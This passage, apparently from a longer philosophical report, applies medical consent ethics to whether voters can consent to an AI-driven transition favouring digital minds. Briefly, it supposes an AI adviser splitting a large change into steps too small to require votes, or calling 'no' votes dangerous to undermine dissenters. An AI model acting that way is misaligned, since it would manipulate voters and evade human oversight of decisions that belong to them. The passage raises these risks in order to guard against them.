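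This check would get weaker as the transition grew. By the sixth stage, digital minds might have affected everyone's life, and many voters would have grown up with them. The government could keep a record of what people valued before the first stage, but it would not show how those people would have answered new questions or responded to new evidence.

### Digital minds that already exist

A biobank can destroy a blood sample without wronging it, but if voters ended the first stage by deleting its digital minds, they might be doing something morally equivalent to killing thousands of people. If deletion were the only way to end the experiment, it would not really be reversible.

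The best reply is that withdrawing can mean stopping without undoing what has already happened. Parents who find family life too hard cannot send their child back, but they can decide not to have another. Before letting anyone create a digital mind, the government could set aside enough resources to support it for life. If voters then ended the experiment, no more digital minds would be created, but the existing ones would still be supported. After the first stage, this promise would cost humanity at most 1% of its present wealth.

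The government would also have to stop digital minds from copying themselves, or the cost would keep growing. The minds might reasonably object, since few humans would accept a ban on having children. They might also demand a vote on the next stage and win it by outnumbering humans. Humans would therefore need to decide how many minds to create, and what political rights they would have, before creating any.

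This reply works best in the early stages. By the eighth stage, supporting the existing digital minds could take up to 100,000 times humanity's present wealth. Voters could still refuse to create more of them, but humans would already be a tiny minority.

### Many small approvals

A country could approve a transition in nine separate votes and still end up in a future that its people would have rejected at the start. Suppose a voter scores human control over society at 100 today and would never knowingly accept less than 80. Each stage lowers the score by 5 points, which seems small compared with the stage before, so she votes yes every time. After nine votes the score is 55, far below her minimum.

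She could avoid this by comparing each stage with the world before the first one. Her score would fall to exactly 80 after four votes, and she would vote no on the fifth. Every ballot should therefore show what the next stage would add, how much has changed since the beginning, and where the sequence is heading. Voters could also set limits before the first stage, such as a rule that only human judges may decide child custody cases.

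Someone would have to decide when a change was large enough to need a vote. Biobanks have the same problem. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* notes that research is often a continuum, with no clear point at which it needs new consent, and *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* asks who should decide how different a new use has to be to require it. If the adviser decided, it could divide a large change into steps too small to require a vote. A human committee should decide instead, using rules that voters had approved in advance and judging small changes by their combined size.

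Later voters might want to relax the original limits. Forbidding this would impose the values of people alive today on everyone born afterwards, but if a single vote were enough, the limits would do little to prevent drift. One compromise would be to require two votes ten years apart, with no expansion of the digital minds' resources between them.

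## Decisions by surrogates, idealised selves and enhanced humans

A staged transition would let voters learn from experience, but they might never understand some important aspects of its later stages. Someone who understood more could perhaps answer for them. Hospitals already let relatives decide for patients who have lost the capacity to decide for themselves, and software may soon help those relatives work out what the patient would have wanted. Philosophers have also asked what a person would choose if she knew everything relevant. A more drastic idea is to enhance a few humans until they understand the plan and ask them.

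### How surrogates decide for patients

A surrogate normally follows one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, he chooses what the patient would have chosen if she could. Under best interests, he chooses whatever is best for her overall well-being, and surrogates often use this standard when nobody knows what she would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer.

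The factual question of what a patient would have wanted can be very hard to answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive (a record of the treatments a person would accept or refuse), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

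*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. Patients read hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs gave 19,526 pairs of answers, and the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

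The 68% accuracy figure may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. If 68% of patients would refuse a ventilator in a given scenario, a surrogate who always predicted "refuse" would be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The patients were also imagining an illness they did not have. According to the follow-up paper *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers use hypothetical cases because they cannot find out what incapacitated patients want.

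Later work suggests why surrogates misjudge what patients want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. People expected their partner to choose much as they would. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that surrogates who have discussed the patient's wishes in advance are less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, but may be hardly any more accurate.

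A husband decides about his wife's ventilator because she has lost the capacity to decide, and he understands ventilators about as well as she would. Voters still have that capacity but don't understand the outcome of an AI-driven transition. A voter's sister might know the voter's values perfectly and still have no better idea of what life among digital minds would be like.

The best-interests standard would not require predicting the voter's choice, but somebody would have to decide what makes a human life go well in a world that no human has seen. The standard would also leave out much of what she might be voting about. The plan could protect her own well-being and still conflict with what she thinks she owes her grandchildren.

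### Predicting a patient's choice

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to improve on surrogates' guesses. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey a large population about their treatment preferences and record facts such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a category. For example, a young woman's age and background might suggest that she would refuse tube feeding, even if she would have wanted it.

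Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version called the P4. It would use material by or about the patient: emails, blog posts, past treatment decisions, and perhaps answers to questionnaires she completed while well. Developers would further train a large language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text, on this material. They could give her medical records more weight by training the model on them more times than on, say, her shopping history.

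Doctors or relatives could then describe the situation and ask what she would want. The P4 would predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly and with how much certainty. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say to give her family. Ideally, she would have agreed to this in advance and ruled out any data she did not want it to use.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whether or not the material contains evidence about the decision. Suppose the young woman once told a friend by email that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family could read the email and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, but training a model on it would lose that context. If she had written nothing relevant, the model would rely on patterns from other people's writing, and might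 still sound convincingly like her. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them to the family word for word.

This may divide the evidence too sharply. A thousand small remarks about independence, pain and religion might together be good evidence of whether a patient would want tube feeding, even if none of them mentions it and no relative could piece them together. Earp and colleagues hope that the P4 would find such patterns. But much of the evidence would be missing for the transition proposal. A voter's emails might show how much she values self-government, but nobody's emails describe living under minds that humans cannot understand, so on that point the model would be relying on the writing of people who knew no more than she did.

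### How accurate the predictors are

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor of this general kind by applying statistical learning to survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. They tried to predict whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the sort of data found in health records, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

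Language models have done about as well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 treatment choices by each patient, and it correctly predicted about 70% of a further 20 choices. In another of their experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

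*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from outside medicine, in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the 85% is relative to how often people repeated their own answers, while the surrogates' figure is the share of their predictions that were correct. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates.

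Newer models may well do better, but high average accuracy would not be enough for a referendum. Suppose 55% of voters would reject the transition if they understood it, and 45% would accept it. A predictor that was right about 70% of each group would forecast that 52% reject the plan, which gets the majority right. A predictor that was right about 80% of those who would accept it and 60% of those who would reject it would be about as accurate overall, at 69%, but it would forecast that only 42% reject the plan. Such one-sided errors are a real danger if a model relies on the same general patterns whenever it lacks evidence about a particular person.

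### Checking a prediction about an unprecedented outcome

Nobody can fully check a prediction of what a patient who has lost capacity would want, even in an ordinary case. If she never recovers, she can't say whether it was right, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing predictors' answers with what healthy people say about hypothetical cases. Where possible, researchers could also ask people what they want shortly before they lose capacity and shortly after they regain it.

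It is hard to test whether a predictor can forecast how people would vote on the transition if they understood it, because no one has ever been in that position. Researchers could run a partial test using deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, which question a random sample of citizens before and after a weekend of balanced briefings and discussion. A predictor could receive only the first set of answers and try to forecast the second. Success would show that it can predict how people's opinions change when they learn about pensions or energy policy. It would be much weaker evidence that it can predict how their opinions would change if they acquired concepts that no human has.

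The philosopher Schwan asked Earp and colleagues whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. They prefer the second, because a patient might refuse an intravenous drug only out of a morbid fear of needles. This is reasonable in the needle case, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If it forecast that a voter would accept an AI-driven transition and she rejected it despite being well informed, its developers could always claim that fear had kept her from following her deeper values.

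### Whether a predicted choice is a choice

If the predictor were perfect, a government could cancel the referendum, add up the predicted votes and announce the result that the referendum would have produced. Everyone's preference would have counted, but people could still reasonably complain that the government had made a decision that was theirs to make.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, makes a related objection to the P4, arguing that giving a patient the treatment she would have chosen is not the same as respecting her autonomy. If it were, he suggests, a doctor who correctly guessed that a competent patient would prefer a placebo could give her one secretly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. A patient's own decision has priority when she can make one, but when she can't,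 following her former values respects her more than ignoring them does.

Both sides can therefore agree that a prediction should not replace votes in the referendum, even if it is accurate, because voters can decide. Earp and colleagues say that their approach should not override people who can still choose for themselves.

Some people may care more about the result than about who decides. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. A voter might likewise prefer an accurate prediction to her own confused guess, but she could act on that preference by reading the prediction before she voted.

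### What a fully informed self would want

Full-information accounts go further than medical predictors, holding that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Peter Railton defends a version in *Moral Realism* (1986), using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who reasons without mistakes and knows all about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's view this helps explain why clear fluids are good for him.

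The informed self says what she would want if she were about to be in the ordinary person's place, not what she would want for herself. This matters for the transition proposal because a voter who understood everything might enjoy mathematics that would bore the actual voter, but the question would still be what suits the actual voter.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what all of humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky proposed this as a goal for the AI, so treating it as a form of consent is an inference. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box B has done what he would have asked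 for if he had known where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky saw that most cases would be harder than Fred's. He calls uncertainty about what a person's extrapolated wishes would be "spread", and conflict among those wishes "muddle". "Distance" is roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person and get her to agree. Fred's distance is tiny because he only has to look in the box, but a voter's distance from a self who approved of the transition for reasons no human can follow might be enormous. Yudkowsky also thought that the AI should need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it, so conflict among the extrapolated wishes would be a reason not to go ahead with the transition.

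### When hypothetical consent matters

The voter has not agreed to something just because she would agree if she knew more. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes a man who doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell at that price on Wednesday. Idealised consent appeals to a better-informed self instead of a worse-informed one, but that self's agreement is just as hypothetical.

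David Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) that hypothetical consent can matter because autonomy involves two values. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's affairs, which only actual consent respects. The other is non-alienation, or living by one's deep commitments. What a person would consent to can show whether a decision fits those commitments.

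Suppose an unconscious woman is a devout Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds. She cannot exercise sovereignty at that moment, but a transfusion would alienate her from a commitment that runs through her whole life, so her hypothetical refusal is a strong reason against it. If she woke up and refused, doctors could not override her on the grounds that a fully informed version of her would accept.

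Enoch's distinction closely resembles Jacobs's distinction between permission and choosing well. Idealised consent cannot replace the decision of voters who can still speak for themselves, but it might show that the transition fits their deepest commitments. Yudkowsky's "distance" limits how much it can show about those commitments. If the informed self approved only because she had abandoned the voter's commitment to self-government, her approval would be no evidence that the plan honoured that commitment.

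### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that a fully informed self could compare all the lives open to a person. She would need to know what many of those lives are like from the inside, and a written report might not tell her. But if she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel mentions an Amish person who does not know what other ways of life the wider society offers. Someone who remembered dozens of other lives could not experience Amish life as that person does.

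She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would work either, because he sees no reason to expect that anyone could take in so many conflicting memories and judge them from a single stable viewpoint. He also worries that she might regard a return to her old abilities much as people now regard severe brain damage, and advise her ordinary self that life was not worth living.

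In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati adds that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. Some information would also change the person who receives it. If a person changed enough to appreciate every kind of life, her opinion might no longer have any special authority for the person she used to be.

A voter's informed self would face both difficulties. One version of her might spend twenty years in a human town and then twenty among digital minds, and remember the town as a pleasant childhood. Another might live the two periods in reverse order and find the town a relief. The idea of full information gives no way to choose which of them should advise the voter.

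Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggest a reply in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012). An AI could extrapolate a person along many paths and let the resulting versions vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. This avoids having to choose one version, but somebody must still decide which versions get seats. A parliament made up mostly of versions who had lived among digital minds would probably vote differently from one made up mostly of versions from the towns.

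The objection is also weaker against a modest use of the idea, because a voter has only a few plans to compare, while a theory of well-being may have to rank every possible life. A woman who has lived in Lagos and in a Norwegian village can usefully compare them, though each changed how she saw the other. If every plausible version of the voter rejected a plan, regardless of how each version had come about, that would be a good reason to keep the plan off the ballot. Approval by every version would be somewhat less reassuring, because they might all have lost the same commitment along the way.

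Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest when the voter cares about the digital minds' own lives. Her informed self would then have to know what it is like to be a digital mind, and it is hard to see how she could know that and still judge as a human.

### Enhancing some humans first

Unlike idealised selves, which are imaginary, enhanced humans could actually answer questions. Surgeons or engineers might improve some people's memory and reasoning, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers, until those people could follow the adviser's reasons. Voters could then ask them whether the plan was good.

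John Stuart Mill gave a classic argument for asking people with wider experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is more desirable. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Nick Bostrom more ambitiously suggests that some of the things people would value most on reflection may be beyond the reach of present human minds, and he offers this as a reason to explore enhancement. Having enhanced people judge a transition on everyone's behalf is a further step that this report infers from his argument.

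A volunteer would first have to consent to the enhancement. Suppose she has a husband and a son. She could not know beforehand what the enhanced life would be like, or whether she would still enjoy their company, so she would face both difficulties Paul describes. But her consent would be easier to defend than the voters', because she would be risking mainly her own mind, and other people would learn from what happened to her. Her husband and son would also bear some of the risk, as relatives of psychedelic patients do.

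The greater difficulty is interpreting her answer. Before the enhancement, she thought human self-government was worth a large sacrifice. Afterwards, she says she was like a child insisting on steering the car. She may have discovered that her old view was mistaken, or the procedure may have removed a concern she was right to have. Other people might be unable to tell which had happened, and so might she.

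An enhanced woman might also have different interests from her unenhanced neighbours, and could flourish among digital minds that would bewilder them. Someone who gains her hearing as an adult can compare silence with sound as few others can, but that would not entitle her to decide alone whether to close the school for deaf children that she once attended. Her testimony would be valuable, but the families who still use the school would also need a say. Nicholas Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that radical enhancement would change how people evaluate their own experiences and achievements. If so, enhanced people would be poor representatives of those who stayed as they were.

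Finally, she would have to explain her judgement to other people. If the adviser's reasons don't fit into human concepts, she couldn't explain them in those concepts either, even though she was once an ordinary geologist. Removing the enhancement might not help. In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon* (1966), an operation turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius, and when the effect wears off he can no longer understand his own research. Similarly, a volunteer who returned to normal could report that she had once understood why the plan was good, but she could not explain the reasons.

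### Gradual enhancement and better testimony

Enhancing people in smaller steps might help. The first group could become only slightly more capable than ordinary people, and explain what they had learned before a second group went further. Each group would be close enough in ability to the one below to talk to it, and anyone could stop if the changes looked bad.

But a message that passes through many groups can lose its meaning on the way. If each of ten groups conveyed the essential point correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the message would arrive intact only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it would arrive intact about 90% of the time. Voters could not easily measure these rates, because only the higher groups would know the original message. Small steps can also add up to a large change in values, just as nine acceptable stages can add up to an unacceptable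 transition.

A government could make the testimony more useful by recruiting volunteers who disagreed at the start, such as a monk, a trade unionist, a farmer who wanted nothing to do with AI and an AI enthusiast. If they all reached the same opinion, their original values would not explain the agreement. The enhancement procedure still might, so independent teams should use different methods. Another group could spend the same years studying the plan without enhancement, to show how much ordinary study changes people's minds.

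Each volunteer could also take the "ideological Turing test", which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed for political debate. A person taking it tries to state an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell her from one of their own. The enhanced geologist would argue for her old view of self-government, and judges who still held it would try to pick her out from its real supporters. If she failed, voters would have good reason to doubt that she still understood what they stood to lose. Passing would be weaker evidence, since a very capable person might imitate a commitment she no longer felt.

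Everyone could instead be offered voluntary enhancement, introduced slowly over a generation or two. People who wanted to understand more could then decide for themselves, and nobody would have to speak for the rest. Some would decline enhancement, and they should keep their votes. This would take much longer than asking a few volunteers, and it would itself be a transition that people had to accept before they could see where it led. But it could proceed in stages while humans kept control of the new resources.

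### Which function each substitute can serve

A surrogate can give permission for someone else only if that person appointed him, because the permission then comes from the person he represents. A voter could appoint her sister, a preference predictor or the enhanced geologist, provided she understood how much authority she was handing over and could take it back before the final vote. Her choice would not bind a neighbour who had appointed no one. What someone's idealised self would agree to does not count as permission if the actual person can answer for herself. Enhanced volunteers can give permission only for themselves and for people who appoint them.

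The substitutes are more useful for helping voters choose by their own values. A predictor could show a voter which parts of the plan conflict with things she has long cared about. A tool like Marchegiani's, which finds her own words and lets her judge them, would be easier to check. Idealised consent could help a government reject plans that no plausible informed version of its citizens would accept. Enhanced volunteers could give the best evidence about an outcome that ordinary people cannot grasp, especially if the volunteers held opposing views before they were enhanced. Unappointed relatives would add the least, since they know the voter well but understand the transition no better than she does.

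## When valid consent cannot be obtained

Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a citizen cannot opt out of the transition on her own. If she doesn't understand the plan and hasn't appointed anyone to decide for her, a government that wants to go ahead needs a justification other than her consent. Medicine has rules for studying and treating people who cannot refuse an intervention or cannot judge it. These rules do not concern AI, so applying them to the transition is an inference.

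### Interventions that reach a whole community

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to different treatments. Some of these trials test treatments that no individual could decline. In *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue*, Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021) divided part of the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta into 24 areas. In 12 of them, they released mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that makes them worse at spreading dengue. Among people who came to clinics with a fever, 2.3% of those from treated areas had dengue, compared with 9.4% of those from untreated areas.

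Community leaders approved the mosquito releases after a public information campaign. The patients agreed to give blood samples, but a resident who disliked the experiment could not keep the mosquitoes out of her street. Stopping the releases would not have brought the old mosquitoes back, because the released ones carried a bacterium that spreads through the local population on its own.

*The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) allows an ethics committee to waive individual consent only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. A "gatekeeper", such as a hospital director or a village leader, may permit the group to take part if she has legitimate authority to do so, but she cannot consent on behalf of its members. A government that approved the transition would be a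 gatekeeper, so its approval would not count as the consent of citizens who had not understood the plan. The waiver would not apply either, because the transition would pose more than minimal risk.

A defender of the transition could reply that the people of Yogyakarta reasonably accepted the release of mosquitoes meant to reduce dengue, an irreversible change that few of them understood in detail. But they knew what dengue was and what having less of it would be like. Scientists had also released such mosquitoes in Australia years earlier, and independent experts could check the results.

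### Patients whom nobody can ask in time

Ambulance crews treat people who are unconscious and may die within minutes, and researchers can't test better treatments for them if every patient must consent first. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, therefore created a "narrow exception" for emergency research in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996). The table lists the main conditions in the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 50.24 Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, and how the transition proposal would fare against them.

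| Condition for emergency research | Whether the transition proposal would meet it |
|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Only if present arrangements were about to cause a catastrophe |
| She cannot consent, and there is no time to get consent from someone who may decide for her | No, because voters can answer, even if they don't understand the plan |
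| Animal studies and other evidence suggest the treatment could benefit her directly, at a reasonable risk | Doubtful, because humans might become much richer but nobody has tested the plan |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception | Doubtful, because people could start with a smaller plan that they understood better |
| Researchers consult the community, and publish their plans beforehand and the results afterwards | Partly, because the results would come too late to change anything |

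According to the FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, researchers must also get the agency's written authorisation before they start. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* lists another safeguard, an independent committee to monitor the data. Researchers must also tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as they can, and either may end her participation.

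Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that through this consultation and disclosure the community in essence "consents". That is too generous, since the rule requires researchers to consult the community's representatives but not to win their agreement. Even consultation can be hard to do well. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* reports that most people who commented on this part of the proposed rule supported it, but some thought researchers could not possibly fulfil it.

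A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, shows how researchers can stretch this exception. From 2003 to 2006, American ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt water. People who objected in advance could wear a bracelet saying so, a way to refuse that no citizen would have in the transition. Ambulances didn't carry blood, so the case for an exception was fairly good until the patient reached hospital. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it there for up to 12 hours, even though the hospital had blood. In an open letter to ethics committees (2006), Kipnis, King and Nelson argued that this stage did not qualify for the exception, because a satisfactory treatment was available by then. In the published results, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that may have been due to chance.

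A government could make the same mistake with the transition. Suppose a war between AI-equipped states were days away, and only the adviser's plan could prevent it. That might justify acting before anyone understood the plan, but only while the emergency lasted. Digital minds could run the missile defences until the danger passed, but the emergency would not justify giving them 99.99% of the new resources permanently.

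### Children and other people who cannot consent

Unconscious patients usually wake up, and researchers can then ask for their consent, but a four-year-old will not be able to give it for years. US regulations still allow research on children but limit the risks. Counsel Stack's *Protection of Human Subjects* has separate sections for studies with no more than minimal risk and for riskier studies that could directly benefit the child. Minimal risk is no greater than the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. In the riskier studies, the expected benefit to the child must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit to risk must be at least as good as that of the available alternatives.

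The rules are much stricter when the benefit would go to other people. Researchers may then expose a child to only a minor increase over minimal risk, and only to learn something of vital importance about a condition she has. A study that fits none of these categories needs federal approval, which requires expert review and a chance for the public to comment.

Researchers need a parent's permission to enrol a child in a study, and they must normally ask the child as well if she is old enough to have a view. "Assent" means that she actively agrees, so silence does not count. A seven-year-old may not understand what a control group is, but she can understand that a nurse wants to put a needle in her arm, and she can say no. If the blood sample would only help other children, researchers must normally accept her refusal. If she has cancer and a promising drug is available only in the trial,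 her parents may enrol her despite her refusal. *The Belmont Report* similarly says that researchers should honour the objections of adults who cannot consent, unless the study offers a therapy they could not get elsewhere.

### What a similar rule would permit

The rules for children address how much risk others may impose on people who cannot understand it, and the same question arises for adult voters. Treating voters like children would be insulting, but competent adults should, if anything, have more protection, because nobody has a parent's authority over them.

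Under such a rule, a government could take steps that posed only minimal risk to people who did not understand them. It might run a small research centre with a few digital minds, provided they could not copy themselves or escape. Deciding what counts as minimal would be difficult, though. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk that natural causes will destroy humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk over the next century, which comes mostly from human technology, at about 1 in 6. If minimal risk were judged against the second figure, a reckless plan could seem no riskier than ordinary modern life.

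A child in a dangerous neighbourhood faces higher daily risks than other children, but that does not justify exposing her to greater risks in research. In *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004), the US Institute of Medicine recommended using the daily risks of average, healthy children as the baseline for judging research risks to any child. By the same reasoning, the risks created by careless AI development should not make further risks from AI easier to justify.

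A riskier step would have to benefit the humans who bore the risk at least as much as the alternatives would. The transition proposal fails this test. It would give humans 0.01% of new resources and digital minds the other 99.99%, but humans could receive the same share while the rest was kept in reserve, which would leave them just as rich and much safer. The proposal would pass only if human prosperity depended on the full transfer.

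The benefits to digital minds could be enormous, but under this rule they would justify at most a minor increase in the risk to people who didn't understand it. A total utilitarian would object that a small danger to eight billion humans should not outweigh good lives for trillions of digital minds. The objection is serious, but a doctor may not take bone marrow from an unconscious stranger to save a dozen patients, though the stranger could choose to donate it. Voters who understood the danger could likewise choose to accept it for the sake of digital minds. The rule would only stop others from making that choice on behalf of people who did not understand the danger.

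Dissent would also matter a great deal. Parents can override a child's refusal when the treatment is mainly for the child's benefit, whereas the transition would mainly benefit others. Voters who cannot follow the adviser's reasoning can still object to parts of the plan they do understand, such as being unable to go back.

### Refusing without understanding

People who understand too little to accept the transition may also understand too little to reject it. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court applied informed consent to refusals. Rena Truman's family doctor, Claude Thomas, had treated her for six years and recommended a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer. Dr Thomas testified that she refused it at least twice because she could not afford it. He offered to let her pay later, but she wanted to pay in cash. He never told her what could happen if she went without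 the test. By the time another doctor found her cervical cancer, it was too late to operate, and she died at 30.

In *Truman v. Thomas*, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient who declines a recommended test about the material risks of declining it. The court was "sharply divided", as the California Court of Appeal put it in *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989). The dissent objected that explaining a pap smear might be easy, but the new duty extended far beyond pap smears and would burden doctors too much. That objection would not apply to an adviser that could talk to every voter at length, so such an adviser would have to describe the dangers of a "no" vote as carefully as those of a "yes" vote.

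The later case, *Scalere v. Stenson*, shows a gap in this protection. A surgeon had proposed no further treatment after an operation, and the judges held that he therefore had no duty to disclose the risks of going without it. Similarly, if a government never proposed a transition to voters, it might never have to explain how AI was already changing the country, and that default could escape scrutiny.

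Uninformed refusal and uninformed consent still have different effects. Dr Thomas should have told Mrs Truman about the risk, but her misunderstanding did not entitle him to perform the test anyway. A refusal can be effective without much understanding because, unlike consent, it does not waive a right. But someone who refuses in ignorance is no more likely to choose by her own values than someone who consents in ignorance. Mrs Truman presumably wanted to live, and refusing the test lowered her chances.

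Some philosophers think more dangerous choices require more understanding. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that a patient may be competent to accept a safe, effective treatment but not to refuse it, because refusing is much riskier. This is plausible in medicine, where other doctors can confirm which option is riskier. In a referendum, it would give an AI adviser too much power. The adviser could cast doubt on the competence of everyone who disagreed with it by announcing that a "no" vote was the more dangerous choice.

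### The changing default and the cost of delay

A voter who rejects the transition might not keep the life she has now, even if she expects to. Rival countries could keep building more powerful AI, or digital minds could already exist and be growing in number. She might understand life ten years after a "no" vote hardly better than life after the transition, so familiarity can't be the main reason for favouring refusal.

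A better reason is that people who refuse now can usually accept later. This holds only for some refusals. If voters rejected the transition by launching the new resources into a black hole, or by permanently destroying every machine that could run a digital mind, their decision would be as irreversible as accepting the plan, and they would need to understand it just as well. Voting "not yet" requires less understanding, because later voters can correct a mistake.

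Waiting could still cause a lot of harm. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might live if AI transformed medicine sooner. A government could avoid much of this harm by spending some of the new resources on research and hospitals while keeping the rest in reserve. But any cures that depended on the full transition would be delayed, and some people with fatal illnesses might die before the cures arrived.

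How delay affects digital minds depends on whether they exist yet. If some were already running on cramped, slow computers, delay would harm them as it would harm a family stuck in a refugee camp. A government could relieve them without carrying out the whole plan. Minds that nobody has created can't suffer from waiting, although a total utilitarian would still count the happy lives they might have had as a loss.

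Even a total utilitarian has reason to be patient. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while delays are likely to last years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, waiting 10 million years would lose only 1% of it. He concludes that reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom also notes that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people who are already alive, so the dying man could reasonably want to hurry.

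This argument assumes that waiting makes a good outcome more likely. That might be true if people spent thirty years experimenting with small groups of digital minds, but waiting might make a good outcome less likely if rival states raced each other in secret during that time.

### Forbidding the transition until people can consent

One conclusion is that nobody may carry out the transition until people can give valid consent to it. Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping argument for this. In *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he accuses the companies releasing chatbots of "running an experiment on 8 billion people" and doubts that any of those people consented. He applies the charge to superintelligence on Steven Bartlett's podcast, which an internet user, shanzson, transcribes in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*. When Bartlett says he would not drink a liquid with a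 1% chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars, Yampolskiy replies that with superintelligence everyone would die, and that the choice isn't one person's to make. He then argues that the experiment can never be ethical, because people must comprehend what they consent to and nobody can comprehend systems that are unexplainable and unpredictable.

Yampolskiy is right that a company's willingness to take a risk does not entitle it to impose the risk on others. His argument that people cannot consent to systems they cannot understand is weaker. People can consent to a gamble if they know it is one, and they may be able to understand an outcome without understanding the machine that produces it. Emergency research also shows that an experiment without consent is not always unethical. Yampolskiy says on a podcast that people should ask permission from those their work will affect. If permission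 were impossible by definition, asking for it would be pointless, and a ban "until people can consent" would be permanent.

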